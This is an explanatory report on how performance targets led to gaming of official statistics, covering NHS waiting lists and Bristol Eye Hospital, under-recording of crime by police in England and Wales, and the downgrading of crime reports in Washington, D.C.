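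According to *NHS waiting time data for elective surgery unreliable*, the auditors who examined 650 cases at seven trusts for a 2014 report also could not tell whether the errors they found were deliberate, but the errors tended to conceal delays more than exaggerate them. Random errors should lengthen about as many waits as they shorten, so this pattern is some evidence of pressure on the figures, though a misunderstood rule about when to stop the clock could also produce it.

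### Bristol Eye Hospital and the wrong order of treatment

A hospital could also meet the 18-month limit with accurate records, by operating on the patients closest to the limit instead of those in most need. The National Audit Office asked 558 consultants about this in 2001. Public Finance's *Waiting time targets put before urgent operations* (2001) reported that almost 300 said they would treat patients out of clinical order to help meet the targets, and around 20 per cent had done so frequently in 1999/2000. HSJ reported one example in which surgeons performed routine vasectomy reversals while patients were waiting for bladder tumour surgery. The waiting list accurately recorded how long everyone had waited, but didn't show that less urgent patients had been treated first.

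Bristol Eye Hospital is the best-known case of neglect under the waiting-time targets. There was a target for new patients' first outpatient appointments but none for follow-up appointments, such as the regular checks that patients with glaucoma needed. Richard Harrad, the clinical director, told the House of Commons Public Administration Committee that the hospital had met the target for new patients "at the expense of cancellation and delay of follow-up appointments". BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003) put the cancellations at more than 1,000 a month.

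His evidence, which the committee published in July 2003, included the claim that 25 patients had lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result. The number came from clinical incident forms, which staff fill in when something has gone wrong. Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low, presumably because staff don't report every incident. But some of these patients had diseases that can destroy sight even with prompt care, and an incident form can't show what would have happened if the appointment had gone ahead. The figure carries weight because it comes from a senior doctor describing his own hospital, but it didn't come from a controlled study.

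Newspapers soon exaggerated the number. Tony Wright, who chaired the committee, told the Commons the following February that it had grown from tens to hundreds and then, in The Sun, to thousands (Hansard, 2004). In the same debate, he apologised to the hospital's medical director for the week the director had been through. Wright also said that almost none of the committee's witnesses wanted to get rid of targets altogether, since targets had given public services a focus.

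Bristol is an example of output distortion by neglect. New patients benefited from getting appointments sooner, but patients whom no target covered were harmed. Follow-up appointments still have no waiting-list target of their own. The eye doctors' professional body, RCOphth (2025), complained that NHS England doesn't regularly publish data on follow-up waits, and cited research that ophthalmology has more of them than any other specialty. The health service's safety investigators, HSSIB, found that few hospital eye services were submitting data on follow-up delays, and that among eye patients awaiting follow-up, those with glaucoma were at the greatest risk of avoidable sight loss.

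### England compared with Scotland, and the evidence on readmissions

Despite this gaming, patients in England got their operations sooner. The maximum waiting time allowed fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported virtually nobody waiting more than a year for planned admission. The share of the waiting list that had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

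The economist Carol Propper and her co-authors used Scotland as a control group to estimate how much of the English improvement came from the targets. According to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, they used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England. If, for example, the share of patients with long waits fell by five percentage points in England and rose by two in Scotland over the same period, the estimated effect would be a fall of seven points. The method removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique, but it assumes that waits would have moved in parallel without the policy. Propper's team concluded that the targets lowered waiting times.

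England also increased its health spending in these years, but money alone is unlikely to explain the result. Bevan and Hamblin cite research that found differences in total funding didn't account for the UK countries' differing performance. They also note that Scotland's published statistics left out large numbers of people who were waiting. If so, the published figures understate Scottish waits and may understate England's advantage.

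In 2018, Shimaa Elkomy and Graham Cookson used data from 161 English hospital trusts to study whether shorter waits came with worse care. Trusts with shorter average waits tended to have higher rates of readmission within 28 days, which suggests that some were sending patients home too early to free beds. But patients at trusts with shorter waits also tended to report larger health gains. OHE, a health economics institute that Cookson was about to join as director, suggests that some hospitals became more efficient, for instance by moving to day surgery, while others rushed patients out.

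The result on readmissions is an association, so it does not show that the targets caused the extra readmissions. Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, and illness affects both how quickly patients can leave and how likely they are to return. Still, the gains patients reported suggest that the shorter waits had some value. Propper's comparison is the better evidence that the policy shortened waits, and Elkomy and Cookson's study is a reason to doubt that the shorter waits had no drawbacks.

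### Waiting-list validation in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals still take patients off waiting lists without treating them, in far larger numbers than the nine trusts did and mostly for good reasons. In a process called validation, they check a list and remove entries that no longer belong there, such as duplicates and people who have been treated elsewhere. Luke Evans (2026), a Conservative shadow health minister and a critic of the government's figures, agrees that hospitals should validate their lists.

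Nobody publishes the number of patients removed by validation. The closest figure is for "unreported removals", which NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) defines as what is left over when the list doesn't add up:

unreported removals = list at start + new cases − reported completions − list at end

If a waiting list starts at 1,000 cases, gains 200, and staff report 170 completions, it should end at 1,030. If it ends at 1,000, there are 30 unreported removals. Some of these will be the result of validation. Others will be patients who missed their first appointment, or whose treatment was recorded too late for the monthly deadline. Removals through validation can also be counted among the ordinary completions if staff record them in time.

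Evans writes that more than 350,000 patients were removed from waiting lists "without receiving treatment" in March 2026, almost 100,000 more than in February. If he means unreported removals, his description goes beyond the evidence, because these can include patients who have started treatment. NHS England knew the reason for 113,000 of the unreported removals in 2025, and in 49 per cent of these the patient had started treatment. Those 113,000 are a small subset of unreported removals and predate the increase in March.

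The government's answer was also too simple. According to Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth told the Commons in June that over 85 per cent of removals were "a result of patient care". The 85 per cent are reported completions, which include patients who declined treatment, whom doctors decided not to treat, or who died while waiting. Only half of the reported completions in 2025 happened because the patient started treatment. Smyth added that unreported removals had been below pre-pandemic levels since the pandemic ended. This is true of their average share of all removals, which fell from 17 to 14 per cent, but Evans's figure for March is well above the pre-pandemic average of 281,000 a month.

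Small changes in removals can have a large effect on the reported size of the waiting list. Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025) gives an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month over two years, while the whole list fell by only 29,814 between April and May 2025. A rise of about an eighth in removals would be enough to cause that fall. Analysts disagree about how much of the longer decline came from removals. QualityWatch, a project of the Health Foundation and the Nuffield Trust, concluded that most of the decline was not due to more clinical activity, according to HSJ. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* put the share due to removals much lower. Removals happen every month under every government, so estimates depend heavily on how many removals analysts treat as normal.

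The data have not always supported suspicions of gaming. The Times attributed a fall of 86,000 in the waiting list in November 2025 to validation, which the government denied. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, by a specialist in waiting-list analysis, found that unreported removals were not particularly high that month, though it warned that the data were poor.

The jump in removals in March 2026 looks more suspicious because of its timing. Between January and March, NHS England had spent £120 million to help trusts meet an interim target of seeing 65 per cent of patients within 18 weeks. The waiting list then grew for two months, to 7.28 million at the end of May. This resembles the week in 2003 when hospitals brought in extra staff because the government was measuring emergency waits. But a thorough clean-up of the list at the end of the financial year would produce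 the same jump, and the extra money also paid for real treatment.

Payments for validation give trusts a further reason to remove people from waiting lists. A letter from the shadow health secretary, Stuart Andrew (2026), collects ministers' answers on the subject. NHS England paid £33 for each additional case closed above an agreed baseline, and spent £32.5 million on validation in 2025/26. At that rate, the whole sum would cover almost a million closures. During a validation "sprint" from April to June 2025, hospitals made around 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier.

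Deleting a duplicate entry from a waiting list isn't gaming, even if the hospital is paid for it. Removal becomes gaming when staff remove a patient who still needs treatment, or make little effort to check, because the removal helps meet a target or earns the hospital £33. National guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the referring doctor, and the hospital must write to both the patient and the GP. Ministers have described these safeguards to MPs but have given no figures on how often hospitals follow them or how many patients hospitals have removed by mistake.

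The most useful figure would be the number of removed patients who later had to rejoin the list, since there should be few of them if the list was cleaned properly. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) said that the published statistics don't identify these patients or clearly separate people who were treated from people who were removed without treatment. It had concluded in March that the statistics still met its code of practice, and it has asked NHS England to publish more about why cases close.

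## Crime recording in England and Wales

Police can remove a crime from their records, just as a hospital can remove a patient from a waiting list, for good or bad reasons. They can also leave the crime unrecorded in the first place. In 2014, inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales failed to record almost one in five crimes reported to them. Serving and retired officers had already told Parliament that forces did this to meet targets, but the inspectors found little hard evidence of that motive. They also found that police rarely recorded offences under the wrong heading, although the officers had described this practice at length.

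### From the victim's call to the published figure

Suppose a man rang the police to say that two strangers had pushed him to the ground and taken his phone. The call-handler would open an incident report and code it as a robbery, but in most forces this didn't yet create a crime record. An officer usually visited the victim first and then decided whether a crime had taken place. *Crime-recording* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects police forces, says that many of the problems arose at this stage.

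The Home Office, the interior ministry, sets the rules for counting crimes. Police had to record a crime if, on the balance of probability, the victim's account described a crime in law and no credible evidence contradicted it. They didn't need a suspect, proof, or a victim willing to go to court. The rules allowed up to 72 hours for the decision, and some officers used the time to test the victim's account first, a practice known as "investigate to record". If a passer-by reported an attack and nobody could find the victim, the police logged a "crime-related incident", which didn't count as a crime.

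The officer then decided what had happened and classified it. Taking a phone by force is robbery, snatching it without violence is theft, and a phone that its owner dropped is lost property, which is not a crime. The officer also decided how many crimes to record, since an attack by one gang on two people counts as two.

Police could later cancel the record, which they called "no-criming". They were supposed to have additional verifiable information that no crime had happened, such as CCTV footage of the man dropping his phone with nobody near him. A few other grounds were allowed, such as the record duplicating another or belonging to a different force. If the investigation found no evidence either way, the crime had to stay recorded.

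The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2023 to 2024* explains that the police give each recorded offence an outcome. A crime can count as solved without a trial, because police can deal with lesser offences through an out-of-court disposal, such as a caution, a penalty notice, a cannabis warning, or a "community resolution" in which the offender might apologise or pay for the damage.

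Each force sends its totals to the Home Office, which checks them for anomalies and passes them to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) for quarterly publication. These checks may catch an unusual jump in the totals, but they can't detect a robbery that an officer recorded as lost property.

### How targets affect each decision

A target for lower crime gives the police a reason to disbelieve someone who reports a stolen phone, to record a robbery as a theft, or to cancel a crime record. A target for solving more crimes, known as a detection target, can have the same effect because the detection rate is the number of solved crimes divided by the number of recorded crimes. If a force records 100 burglaries and solves 20, its rate is 20 per cent. If it leaves 20 of the unsolved burglaries unrecorded, its rate rises to 25 per cent and its burglary figure falls by a fifth, without any more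 burglaries being solved.

The targets for reducing recorded crime and raising the detection rate conflict when an offence is easy to solve. An officer who finds someone with a little cannabis discovers the crime and the offender together. Recording the offence adds one to the crime figures, but it also adds a detection for perhaps an hour's work. A rape investigation may take months and end without a charge. If a force is judged on its overall detection rate, it gains more from several cannabis warnings than from one difficult rape case.

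Rodger Patrick, a retired chief inspector from the West Midlands who had researched the subject, described the slang for these practices in the Public Administration Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013). "Cuffing" meant making crimes disappear, like a magician hiding a card up a sleeve, for instance by recording break-ins to five or six cars in one street as a single crime. "Nodding" meant persuading an offender to admit to extra crimes in return for favours. Officers sometimes drove him around so that he could nod at houses he had supposedly burgled. "Skewing" meant moving staff to whatever the force was measured on, for instance from rape or child protection to burglary. Cuffing and nodding are output distortion by manipulation, and skewing is output distortion by neglect.

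HMIC checked 3,842 out-of-court disposals and found nearly 500 in which the offender's history warranted a more severe outcome. Police had often not consulted the victim either. An unsuitable caution would have counted as a solved crime, but this doesn't show that officers were trying to raise their detection figures, because they may have failed to check the offender's record.

### What the officers told Parliament

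The Public Administration Committee took evidence on crime figures in November 2013, ten years after it had heard about Bristol Eye Hospital. Its best-known witness was James Patrick, a serving constable in London's Metropolitan Police who was not related to Rodger Patrick. He had a background in intelligence analysis and had worked on the force's performance data.

He said that officers in his first London borough recorded clear robberies as "theft snatch", a category the Home Office didn't recognise. Some internal reports briefly showed a 400 per cent rise in street robbery. A couple of days later, the same reports showed no rise in robbery but a large rise in theft snatch. Analysts had told him that as many as 300 burglaries could disappear from the system within a couple of weeks after managers intervened.

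His most serious evidence was about sexual offences. He judged that about 80 per cent of the no-crime decisions he examined were wrong, and that 70 per cent of the crime-related incidents should have been recorded as crimes. He applied his findings to a year of data and estimated that the force was under-recording rape and other serious sexual offences by 22 to 25 per cent. Staff in the unit that checked crime reports told him that some officers kept cases out of the figures until they had solved them. They also attributed part of the problem to ignorance of the counting rules.

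The other witnesses supported much of this. Peter Barron, a former detective chief superintendent in the same force, said that managers reviewed individual crimes at daily meetings to find ways to count them as something less important. He said that a politician who asked for 20 per cent less crime wanted 20 per cent fewer victims, but senior officers took it to mean "Record 20% fewer crimes". Officers repeatedly called some robbery victims to try to persuade them that nobody had used violence. Paul Ford of the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, said police were encouraged to arrest people for being drunk and disorderly, which didn't appear in the crime statistics, when they might have arrested them for a public order offence, which did.

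None of them could point to a written order. Ford doubted that any existed, and blamed a culture in which officers believed they had to meet targets to succeed. James Patrick said that targets passed down the ranks until they affected an inspector's or sergeant's appraisal and chances of promotion.

These witnesses had seen the system from inside, and parliamentary privilege protected them. They were also self-selected critics, and two had retired. James Patrick's estimate of under-recording is close to the 26 per cent that inspectors later found nationally for sexual offences. His figure for no-crimes is much further from theirs. They found that 20 per cent of rape no-crimes nationally were wrong, and in the Metropolitan Police they faulted 21 of 90 no-crimes for rape, robbery and violence combined. He may have looked at an unusually bad set of cases, and he gave the committee no sample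 size.

The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, removed the "National Statistics" label from police recorded crime in January 2014. It cited accumulating evidence that the underlying data might be unreliable. The Office for National Statistics would have to show that the data and their auditing were good enough before the label could return. The authority also wanted users to have more information about changes to police records, according to Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics*.

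The committee published *Caught red-handed* that April. It found strong evidence that police under-recorded crime, particularly rape and other sexual crimes, according to UK Parliament's summary, *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). The committee called the evidence that targets distort recording incontrovertible. It wanted the Home Office to tell police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, not to set targets based on recorded crime. It also wanted forces to stop using the figures to decide individual officers' pay and promotion.

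The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* argued in reply that a small number of targets can improve performance if forces use them carefully. Barron similarly thought officers would respond almost immediately if the Home Office measured the quality of their work instead of the number of crimes.

### The inspectorate's audit of 2014

HMIC inspected all 43 police forces between December 2013 and August 2014. Its auditors randomly selected incident reports from each month of the year to October 2013. They used the code that call-handlers first gave each incident, so that they would catch, for example, a burglary later closed as a suspicious incident. They listened to calls, decided which crimes the police should have recorded, and checked whether they had. Experts from outside the audit team reviewed the decisions, and forces could challenge them.

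The national sample contained 6,880 crimes that police should have recorded. After weighting for the size of each force and the mix of offences, HMIC estimated that police had recorded 81 per cent, plus or minus two percentage points. At that rate, police miss 19 crimes for every 81 they record, or about 23 for every 100. HMIC applied this ratio to the official total and estimated that more than 800,000 crimes a year went unrecorded.

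Police failed to record 33 per cent of violent crimes and 26 per cent of sexual offences, compared with 14 per cent of criminal damage and 11 per cent of burglaries. They had not recorded 37 of the 316 reports of rape that the inspectors examined. Police recorded 98 per cent of crimes when a victim spoke directly to a specialist crime-recording centre, but only 55 per cent when a report went to a specialist department that kept its own computer system. Many of the reports to these departments came from social services or the health service and concerned children and vulnerable adults.

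The inspectors then reviewed 3,246 no-crime decisions for rape, robbery and violence, and judged 664 of them wrong. In one case, a 13-year-old girl said an 18-year-old had raped her. Officers investigated properly and found no evidence either way, but they cancelled the crime record, apparently because they didn't believe her. Hampshire got 49 of 88 decisions wrong, while Staffordshire got all 88 right, though samples of this size are only a rough guide to a force's accuracy.

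A high rate of no-criming, or cancelling recorded crimes, isn't necessarily a bad sign. South Wales Police started recording crimes much sooner after the victim's call and at first recorded too many. It later had to cancel almost 10 per cent of those that staff had classified between 15 and 30 minutes after the report.

Wrongful no-criming, the cancelling of crimes already recorded, did great harm to individual victims but had little effect on the total. Police cancelled only 3.1 per cent of recorded crimes. If about a fifth of all cancellations were wrong, as in HMIC's sample, wrongful cancellations removed around six crimes in every thousand. Misclassification wasn't a large problem either, since 96 per cent of records were classified correctly. Recording robberies as "theft snatch" could still have distorted the robbery figures in one London borough, because a small national error rate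 can hide a large local one. The main loss in 2014 came from crimes that police never recorded.

Even this audit missed some crimes, because it could only check reports that had left a trace. An inspector was standing at a police station counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, phone and £40. The clerk wrongly told her that the police couldn't record a crime without the phone's serial number. The clerk said this in front of an inspector, which suggests an honest mistake about the rules. Without the inspector there, nobody would have known about her report.

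### Pressure, poor training and workload

HMIC analysed 1,159 crimes that police had logged as incidents but failed to record as crimes. It attributed about half of these failures to inadequate supervision and 21 per cent to staff who didn't know the rules. It attributed 28 per cent to the police or the victim disengaging, for instance after missed appointments or unreturned calls. In 19 per cent of cases, officers had given no reason for their decision.

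Ignorance of the recording rules was widespread. Only nine forces trained all their staff in crime recording, 26 trained only specialists, and eight trained nobody. The counting rules ran to 410 pages, but HMIC thought most officers needed only about six. Some senior officers wrongly believed that recording a crime by a child under ten would make the child a criminal, although children that young can't be prosecuted.

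But "inadequate supervision" doesn't explain why supervision failed. The record looks the same whether a sergeant was too busy to check a decision or let it stand because the robbery figures were high. HMIC found little over-recording, so the errors were mostly in one direction, which is some evidence of pressure, as with the hospital waiting lists. Here, though, the pattern could also have an innocent explanation, because not recording a crime saves work.

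The inspectors looked for direct evidence of manipulation. They wrote to 20 of the committee's witnesses, but only two replied, and neither could substantiate his claims. More than 17,000 officers and staff answered an online survey. About a fifth of those who handled crime records said that in the previous six months they had felt pressure not to record a crime. They most often blamed supervisors and senior managers, and then workload. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and HMIC couldn't rule out that some had answered twice.

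The fieldwork gave firmer evidence, but only from a few forces. An assistant chief constable had emailed all his staff to say that burglary and robbery figures were too high and that staff should investigate these crimes before recording them. In another force, managers competed over crime figures, and officers felt under subtle pressure to stay within their targets. Several forces admitted that targets had distorted their recording in the past. In its interim report, HMIC wrote that it was difficult to believe none of the failures came from unethical behaviour. In its final report, it attributed the failures mainly to poor leadership, supervision and knowledge. HMIC also acknowledged that it had once strongly promoted the target culture.

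Targets alone don't easily explain the pattern across offences. Burglary was among the offences that managers most wanted to reduce, yet police recorded it better than violence or sexual offences. But the unjustified decisions not to record a crime were concentrated in burglary and criminal damage. Detection targets could explain some of the failures over sexual offences, which are hard to solve. James Patrick had reported that the Metropolitan Police saw an unsolved serious sexual offence as a "dirty word", so officers looked for reasons to cancel it. Reduction targets and detection targets probably both played a part in some forces, but HMIC's data can't show how many crimes were left out of the figures because of each.

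### Police figures compared with the crime survey

The Crime Survey for England and Wales doesn't depend on police classification. Interviewers visit about 35,000 households a year and ask people about crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months, including those they never reported. Statisticians can therefore estimate how many crimes victims reported to the police and compare this with how many the police recorded:

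recording ratio = crimes the police recorded ÷ survey crimes that victims reported to the police

The comparison uses only types of crime that both the survey and police records cover. In 2013/14 victims reported to the police about 430 of every 1,000 such crimes in the survey. If the police recorded 81 per cent of those reports, they recorded about 348 crimes.

| Period | Recording ratio | Conditions at the time |
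|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1999 | About 50 to 60 per cent | No national recording standard |
| Mid-2000s | About 90 per cent | New standard from 2002, outside audits from 2003 to 2007 |
| 2012/13 | 71 per cent | No regular outside audits |
| 2013/14 | 81 per cent | Growing public scrutiny of police figures |

The 81 per cent figure for 2013/14 matches the result of HMIC's audit, which used a completely different method and covered a slightly earlier period. The ONS thought that compliance with the recording standard had gradually eroded after 2007 and improved when public attention returned, and HMIC agreed. The later comparison with hidden tests covers how far inspection can explain the recovery.

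Targets alone can't explain these changes. Police recorded little more than half of reported crime in the 1980s and 1990s, before the government introduced central targets for reducing crime. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics* refers to at least fifty years of research, in Britain and elsewhere, showing that what police record depends on how they see their job. Recording was best in the years after the central targets began, when auditors were also checking it. It worsened once the audits ended and kept worsening after the Home Secretary abolished national targets in 2010. James Patrick told the Public Administration Committee that the abolition meant "absolutely nothing" in London, because the Mayor's office set its own targets.

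Between 2007/08 and 2012/13, recorded crime fell by 32 per cent and crime measured by the survey fell by 19 per cent. If the survey is accurate, more than half of the recorded fall reflected less crime, and the rest came from worse recording. Both measures had been falling since the 1990s, so this doesn't mean that the targets reduced crime.

The survey has its own limits:

- Its figures in this comparison cover only people aged 16 and over who live in households, so they miss crimes against children, businesses and people in institutions.
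- It can't measure crimes without an individual victim, such as drug possession.
- It depends on people remembering what happened and being willing to tell an interviewer.
- Even with 35,000 households, it can't produce reliable figures for a single force.

The survey's crime categories only approximately match those of the police. Police figures in the comparison include some crimes against businesses and children that the survey leaves out, which makes the recording ratio look better than it is. Tim Hope, a criminologist at the University of Salford, thought people trusted the survey too much. The Justice Gap quotes him calling the survey the "whited sepulchre of truth" and police recorded crime "a fallen idol".

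The survey later had quality problems too. In May 2024 it lacked accreditation (the current name for National Statistics status), according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publishes report on the quality of police recorded crime statistics*. It regained accreditation in October 2024, after a review found that its data were again about as good as in the year to March 2020.

### Crime recording since 2014

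Some forces improved quickly once they knew how bad their records were. In June 2013, HMIC found that Kent Police failed to record about one crime in ten and got more than a quarter of the no-crime decisions it examined wrong. By the following January, HMIC reported that recording there was substantially more accurate. In its 2014 report, HMIC told all forces to stop investigating crimes before recording them and asked the Home Office to abolish the 72-hour allowance.

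In 2024, the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the whole system in *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*. Humpherson, in *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics*, told the ONS that forces had made "significant improvements to crime recording since 2014" and that the regulator had more confidence in the data. The review did not restore the label that the figures had lost in 2014, but it was a first step towards considering whether to do so. The regulator said that the Home Office didn't oversee the quality of forces' data closely enough. It asked the Home Office and the ONS to publish a plan by early 2025, and set out what they would have to put right before it reassessed the statistics.

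More accurate recording makes crime appear to rise, or to fall more slowly than it does. In 2013/14 recorded crime fell by 2 per cent, while crime measured by survey fell by 14 per cent. A chief constable who made recording more accurate that year could easily have looked less successful than one who did not. Paul Flynn, an MP on the Public Administration Committee, worried that voters would blame police and crime commissioners for the apparent increase. James Patrick replied that commissioners were politicians and could explain it.

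Changes to the official rules can also lower the figures. In June 2023 the Home Office began letting police count only one crime each time a victim came forward and record fewer crimes of threatening or abusive messages. The next January, figures showed 10 per cent fewer recorded domestic abuse crimes. Jacques (2024), in *'Distorted police statistics' downplay domestic abuse reports, says Commissioner*, reports that Nicole Jacobs, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner, blamed the new rules for downplaying the number of reports. An officer who follows these rules isn't gaming the figures, but the drop isn't evidence that fewer people were abused. Statisticians would need to count both years under the same rules to find out whether abuse had fallen.

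## Crime reclassification in Washington, D.C.

Most of the crimes missing from police figures in England and Wales were never recorded, whereas the dispute in Washington, D.C., is mainly about crimes that officers recorded and their superiors then moved to less serious categories. Four official inquiries into the D.C. figures all found problems, but they examined different things, and not all of them covered whether anyone had misclassified crimes on purpose.

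### How a theft leaves the daily total

The Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) publishes a daily crime report that covers nine categories of offence, including theft but not the misdemeanour of "taking property without right". If a supervisor changes a report from theft to taking property without right, the incident stays in the department's records, but the daily theft total falls by one.

Relabelling crimes produces a downward trend only while the amount of relabelling is growing. Suppose a police district has 1,000 thefts a year and relabels 100 of them in the second year. Its recorded thefts fall by 10 per cent, although the actual number has not changed. If the district had relabelled 100 in both years, both totals would be too low but there would be no fall.

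The best-known allegation is that Tatjana Savoy, commander of the Second District, told two captains to reclassify as many as 390 thefts. Washington City Paper reported on 30 April 2026 that the police department's internal affairs investigators had found this, in a story quoted by Hot Air's *Investigation Finds DC Police Officials Manipulated Crime Stats* (2026). The story had two unnamed sources and attributed this finding to one of them. Within days, the Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring* had shortened the claim to an accusation that Savoy reclassified 390 thefts, omitting "as many as" and the two captains.

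A similar number has better support. Two weeks later, The Washington Times (2026) described the internal affairs report itself. According to the newspaper, investigators found that one captain, George Donigian, had downgraded 360 theft reports to taking property without right. He admitted improperly labelling crimes as less severe and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". His 360 reports may be most of the 390, but the newspaper doesn't connect the two figures.

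The practice seems to be older than the current dispute. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, cites depositions from a whistleblower's lawsuit. One official confirmed that he had asked a captain in April 2018 to solve the "theft problem" that was driving up his district's statistics. The captain and a lieutenant chose the label "taking property without right", and the lieutenant acknowledged that they did so because the daily report didn't track it. In March 2019 another captain emailed officers in the Fourth District asking them to reclassify minor thefts the same way.

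### The allegations of 2025 and the federal takeover

The dispute became public in July 2025, when local television reported that MPD had suspended Michael Pulliam, commander of the Third District. According to Police1, investigators were looking at questionable changes to crime data. Pulliam denied the allegations. His leave had begun about a week after he filed an equal employment complaint against a more senior official, so he had some reason to suspect retaliation. Gregg Pemberton, chair of the police union, said supervisors frequently told officers to downgrade serious felonies.

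In August, President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency, put the police department under federal control for a month and deployed the National Guard. He claimed that crime was worse than the city's figures showed and repeatedly cited Pulliam's suspension. His critics cited those figures as evidence that crime was already falling and the takeover was unnecessary. By then, the administration and its Republican allies in Congress had a political interest in showing that the figures were false, while the city's Democratic leaders had an interest in defending them.

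The Republican-led House Oversight Committee opened an investigation on 25 August. Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, began another the same month. About three dozen officers and detectives complained to the Justice Department about misclassified crimes, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Fox News' *Rank-and-file DC officers accuse superiors of downgrading crimes to mask real levels*.

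### What the inquiries examined

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight Committee, Republican staff, December 2025 | Interviews with eight district commanders | Pressure from the police chief made the figures inaccurate |
| US Attorney's office, from August 2025 | MPD crime reports | A significant number had been misclassified to make crime look lower |
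| MPD internal affairs, report made public in May 2026 | Changed reports in all seven districts, and interviews with officers | 19 officers were linked to misconduct over crime data |
| City inspector general, July 2026 | Policies, supervision and the records system, 2015 to 2025 | Controls had broken down; the accuracy of particular reports was outside the inspection |

Neither federal inquiry led to criminal charges. Only the US Attorney's office could have brought them, since a congressional committee cannot prosecute. The lack of charges doesn't show whether supervisors knew the labels were wrong, because an officer can break the department's rules without committing a crime.

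The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) quotes the commanders without naming them. One described a shooting in which nobody was hit. He had reported it as assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the daily report. A superior called back to say it sounded like "endangerment with a firearm", which does not appear there. The commander asked whether this was a question or an order, and the superior replied that an executive assistant chief had said it was endangerment. The commander changed the classification. Shots that hit nobody could plausibly fit either offence, but another commander testified that senior officers were deciding how to classify such cases before a detective had investigated.

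The commanders also described daily briefings at which they expected the chief, Pamela Smith, to berate them if reported crime had gone up. Some had seen colleagues demoted or removed right after a bad report. Commanders were under pressure to improve on earlier numbers rather than meet a fixed target, which creates a ratchet effect.

The testimony is detailed and fairly consistent, but the witnesses ran the districts where the changes took place and had an interest in blaming the chief. The committee's Republican staff chose the extracts, which include praise for Trump's deployment. Five days later the committee's Democratic staff published their own report, arguing that crime in the city had fallen significantly since 2023. Smith, who had announced her resignation on 8 December, denied the accusations in her farewell speech and said she would never "compromise my integrity for a few crime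 numbers".

### The internal affairs findings and the replies

In early May 2026, MPD put 13 officials on leave and served them with notices of proposed discipline. According to WTOP News' *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* (2026), interim chief Jeffery Carroll stressed that nobody had been fired and said he had confidence in the crime figures. The Washington Times reported that James Comer, the Republican who chairs the Oversight Committee, gave the department until 12 May to hand over its documents and threatened to compel it to do so.

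Two days after that deadline, the newspaper published its account of the 554-page internal affairs report. Investigators had found that thefts, burglaries and assaults had at times been downgraded in all seven districts. Some officials had altered dozens of reports and others hundreds. The Second District had classified a disproportionate number of reports as taking property without right. A gap between districts that apply the same law is a good reason to read the individual reports, though different districts may have different kinds of theft.

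The evidence is stronger against some individuals than others. Donigian admitted mislabelling crimes. Pulliam, who had reclassified 157 offences, said he was making the classifications more accurate. As with the errors in hospital waiting lists, it would help to know whether his changes went mostly in one direction. A lieutenant told investigators that the Seventh District had been "cooking the books" under LaShay Makal, who later became an assistant chief. This is one subordinate's opinion, and he had also called working for her a nightmare.

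Gathright and Davies report in *Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe* that Makal declined to comment and that they could not reach Savoy. Pamela Keith, a lawyer for one of the captains, told them that the investigation was sweeping up managers who had only corrected misclassified reports, a common practice in the department. The officials can contest the proposed discipline, and some cases may go to arbitration and take years.

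The internal investigators, who did not speak to Smith, did not accuse her of ordering anyone to lower the figures, whereas the House committee's Republican staff held her responsible. The internal report is stronger evidence than the staff's that officials changed labels improperly, because it combines altered records with an admission and because the department was accusing its own leaders. If the depositions about 2018 are accurate, pressure from Smith can't fully explain the relabelling, since the Fourth District was relabelling thefts about five years before she became chief.

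### The review unit that closed in 2013

On 22 December 2025, Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the city's inspector general to examine the allegations. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General reported on 28 July, in *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), that the department's controls over crime classification had a prolonged, systemic breakdown between 2015 and 2025.

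The inspectors did not find intentional misreporting, but to avoid duplicating the other investigations, they had decided not to establish whether particular reports were accurate or whether past figures were reliable. Their report therefore neither establishes nor rules out intentional misreporting. The headline of Crozier (2026), *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the Left pinned against Trump*, claims far more than the inspectors found. However, people the inspectors interviewed described supervisors who influenced classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted.

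Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit checked whether the offence on each report matched the officer's written account. Its examiners worked outside the patrol chain of command and could send a report back for correction. While changing to a new records system, MPD disbanded the unit and never replaced it. District commanders and their supervisors then had to catch errors themselves, but they had little time for it and were also accountable for the crime figures. The few reviewers who remained elsewhere worked mainly on the data the department sends to the FBI. MPD's written procedures still gave the disbanded unit the final say in classification disputes.

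The department's current records system, Mark43, made it easy to change reports undetected. An authorised user could alter the offence on an approved report without a second approval, and the system didn't notify the officer who wrote the report. Staff had legitimate reasons to edit reports, such as correcting data for the FBI, but MPD had no document specifying who should be able to do so.

According to the inspector general, Mark43 recorded who edited each report, but no unit routinely reviewed the logs. The department could have used them to find out which supervisors were changing thefts to lesser offences, and how often, well before outsiders began to investigate. FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report* differs from the inspectors' account, attributing the problem partly to edits that were "not consistently logged".

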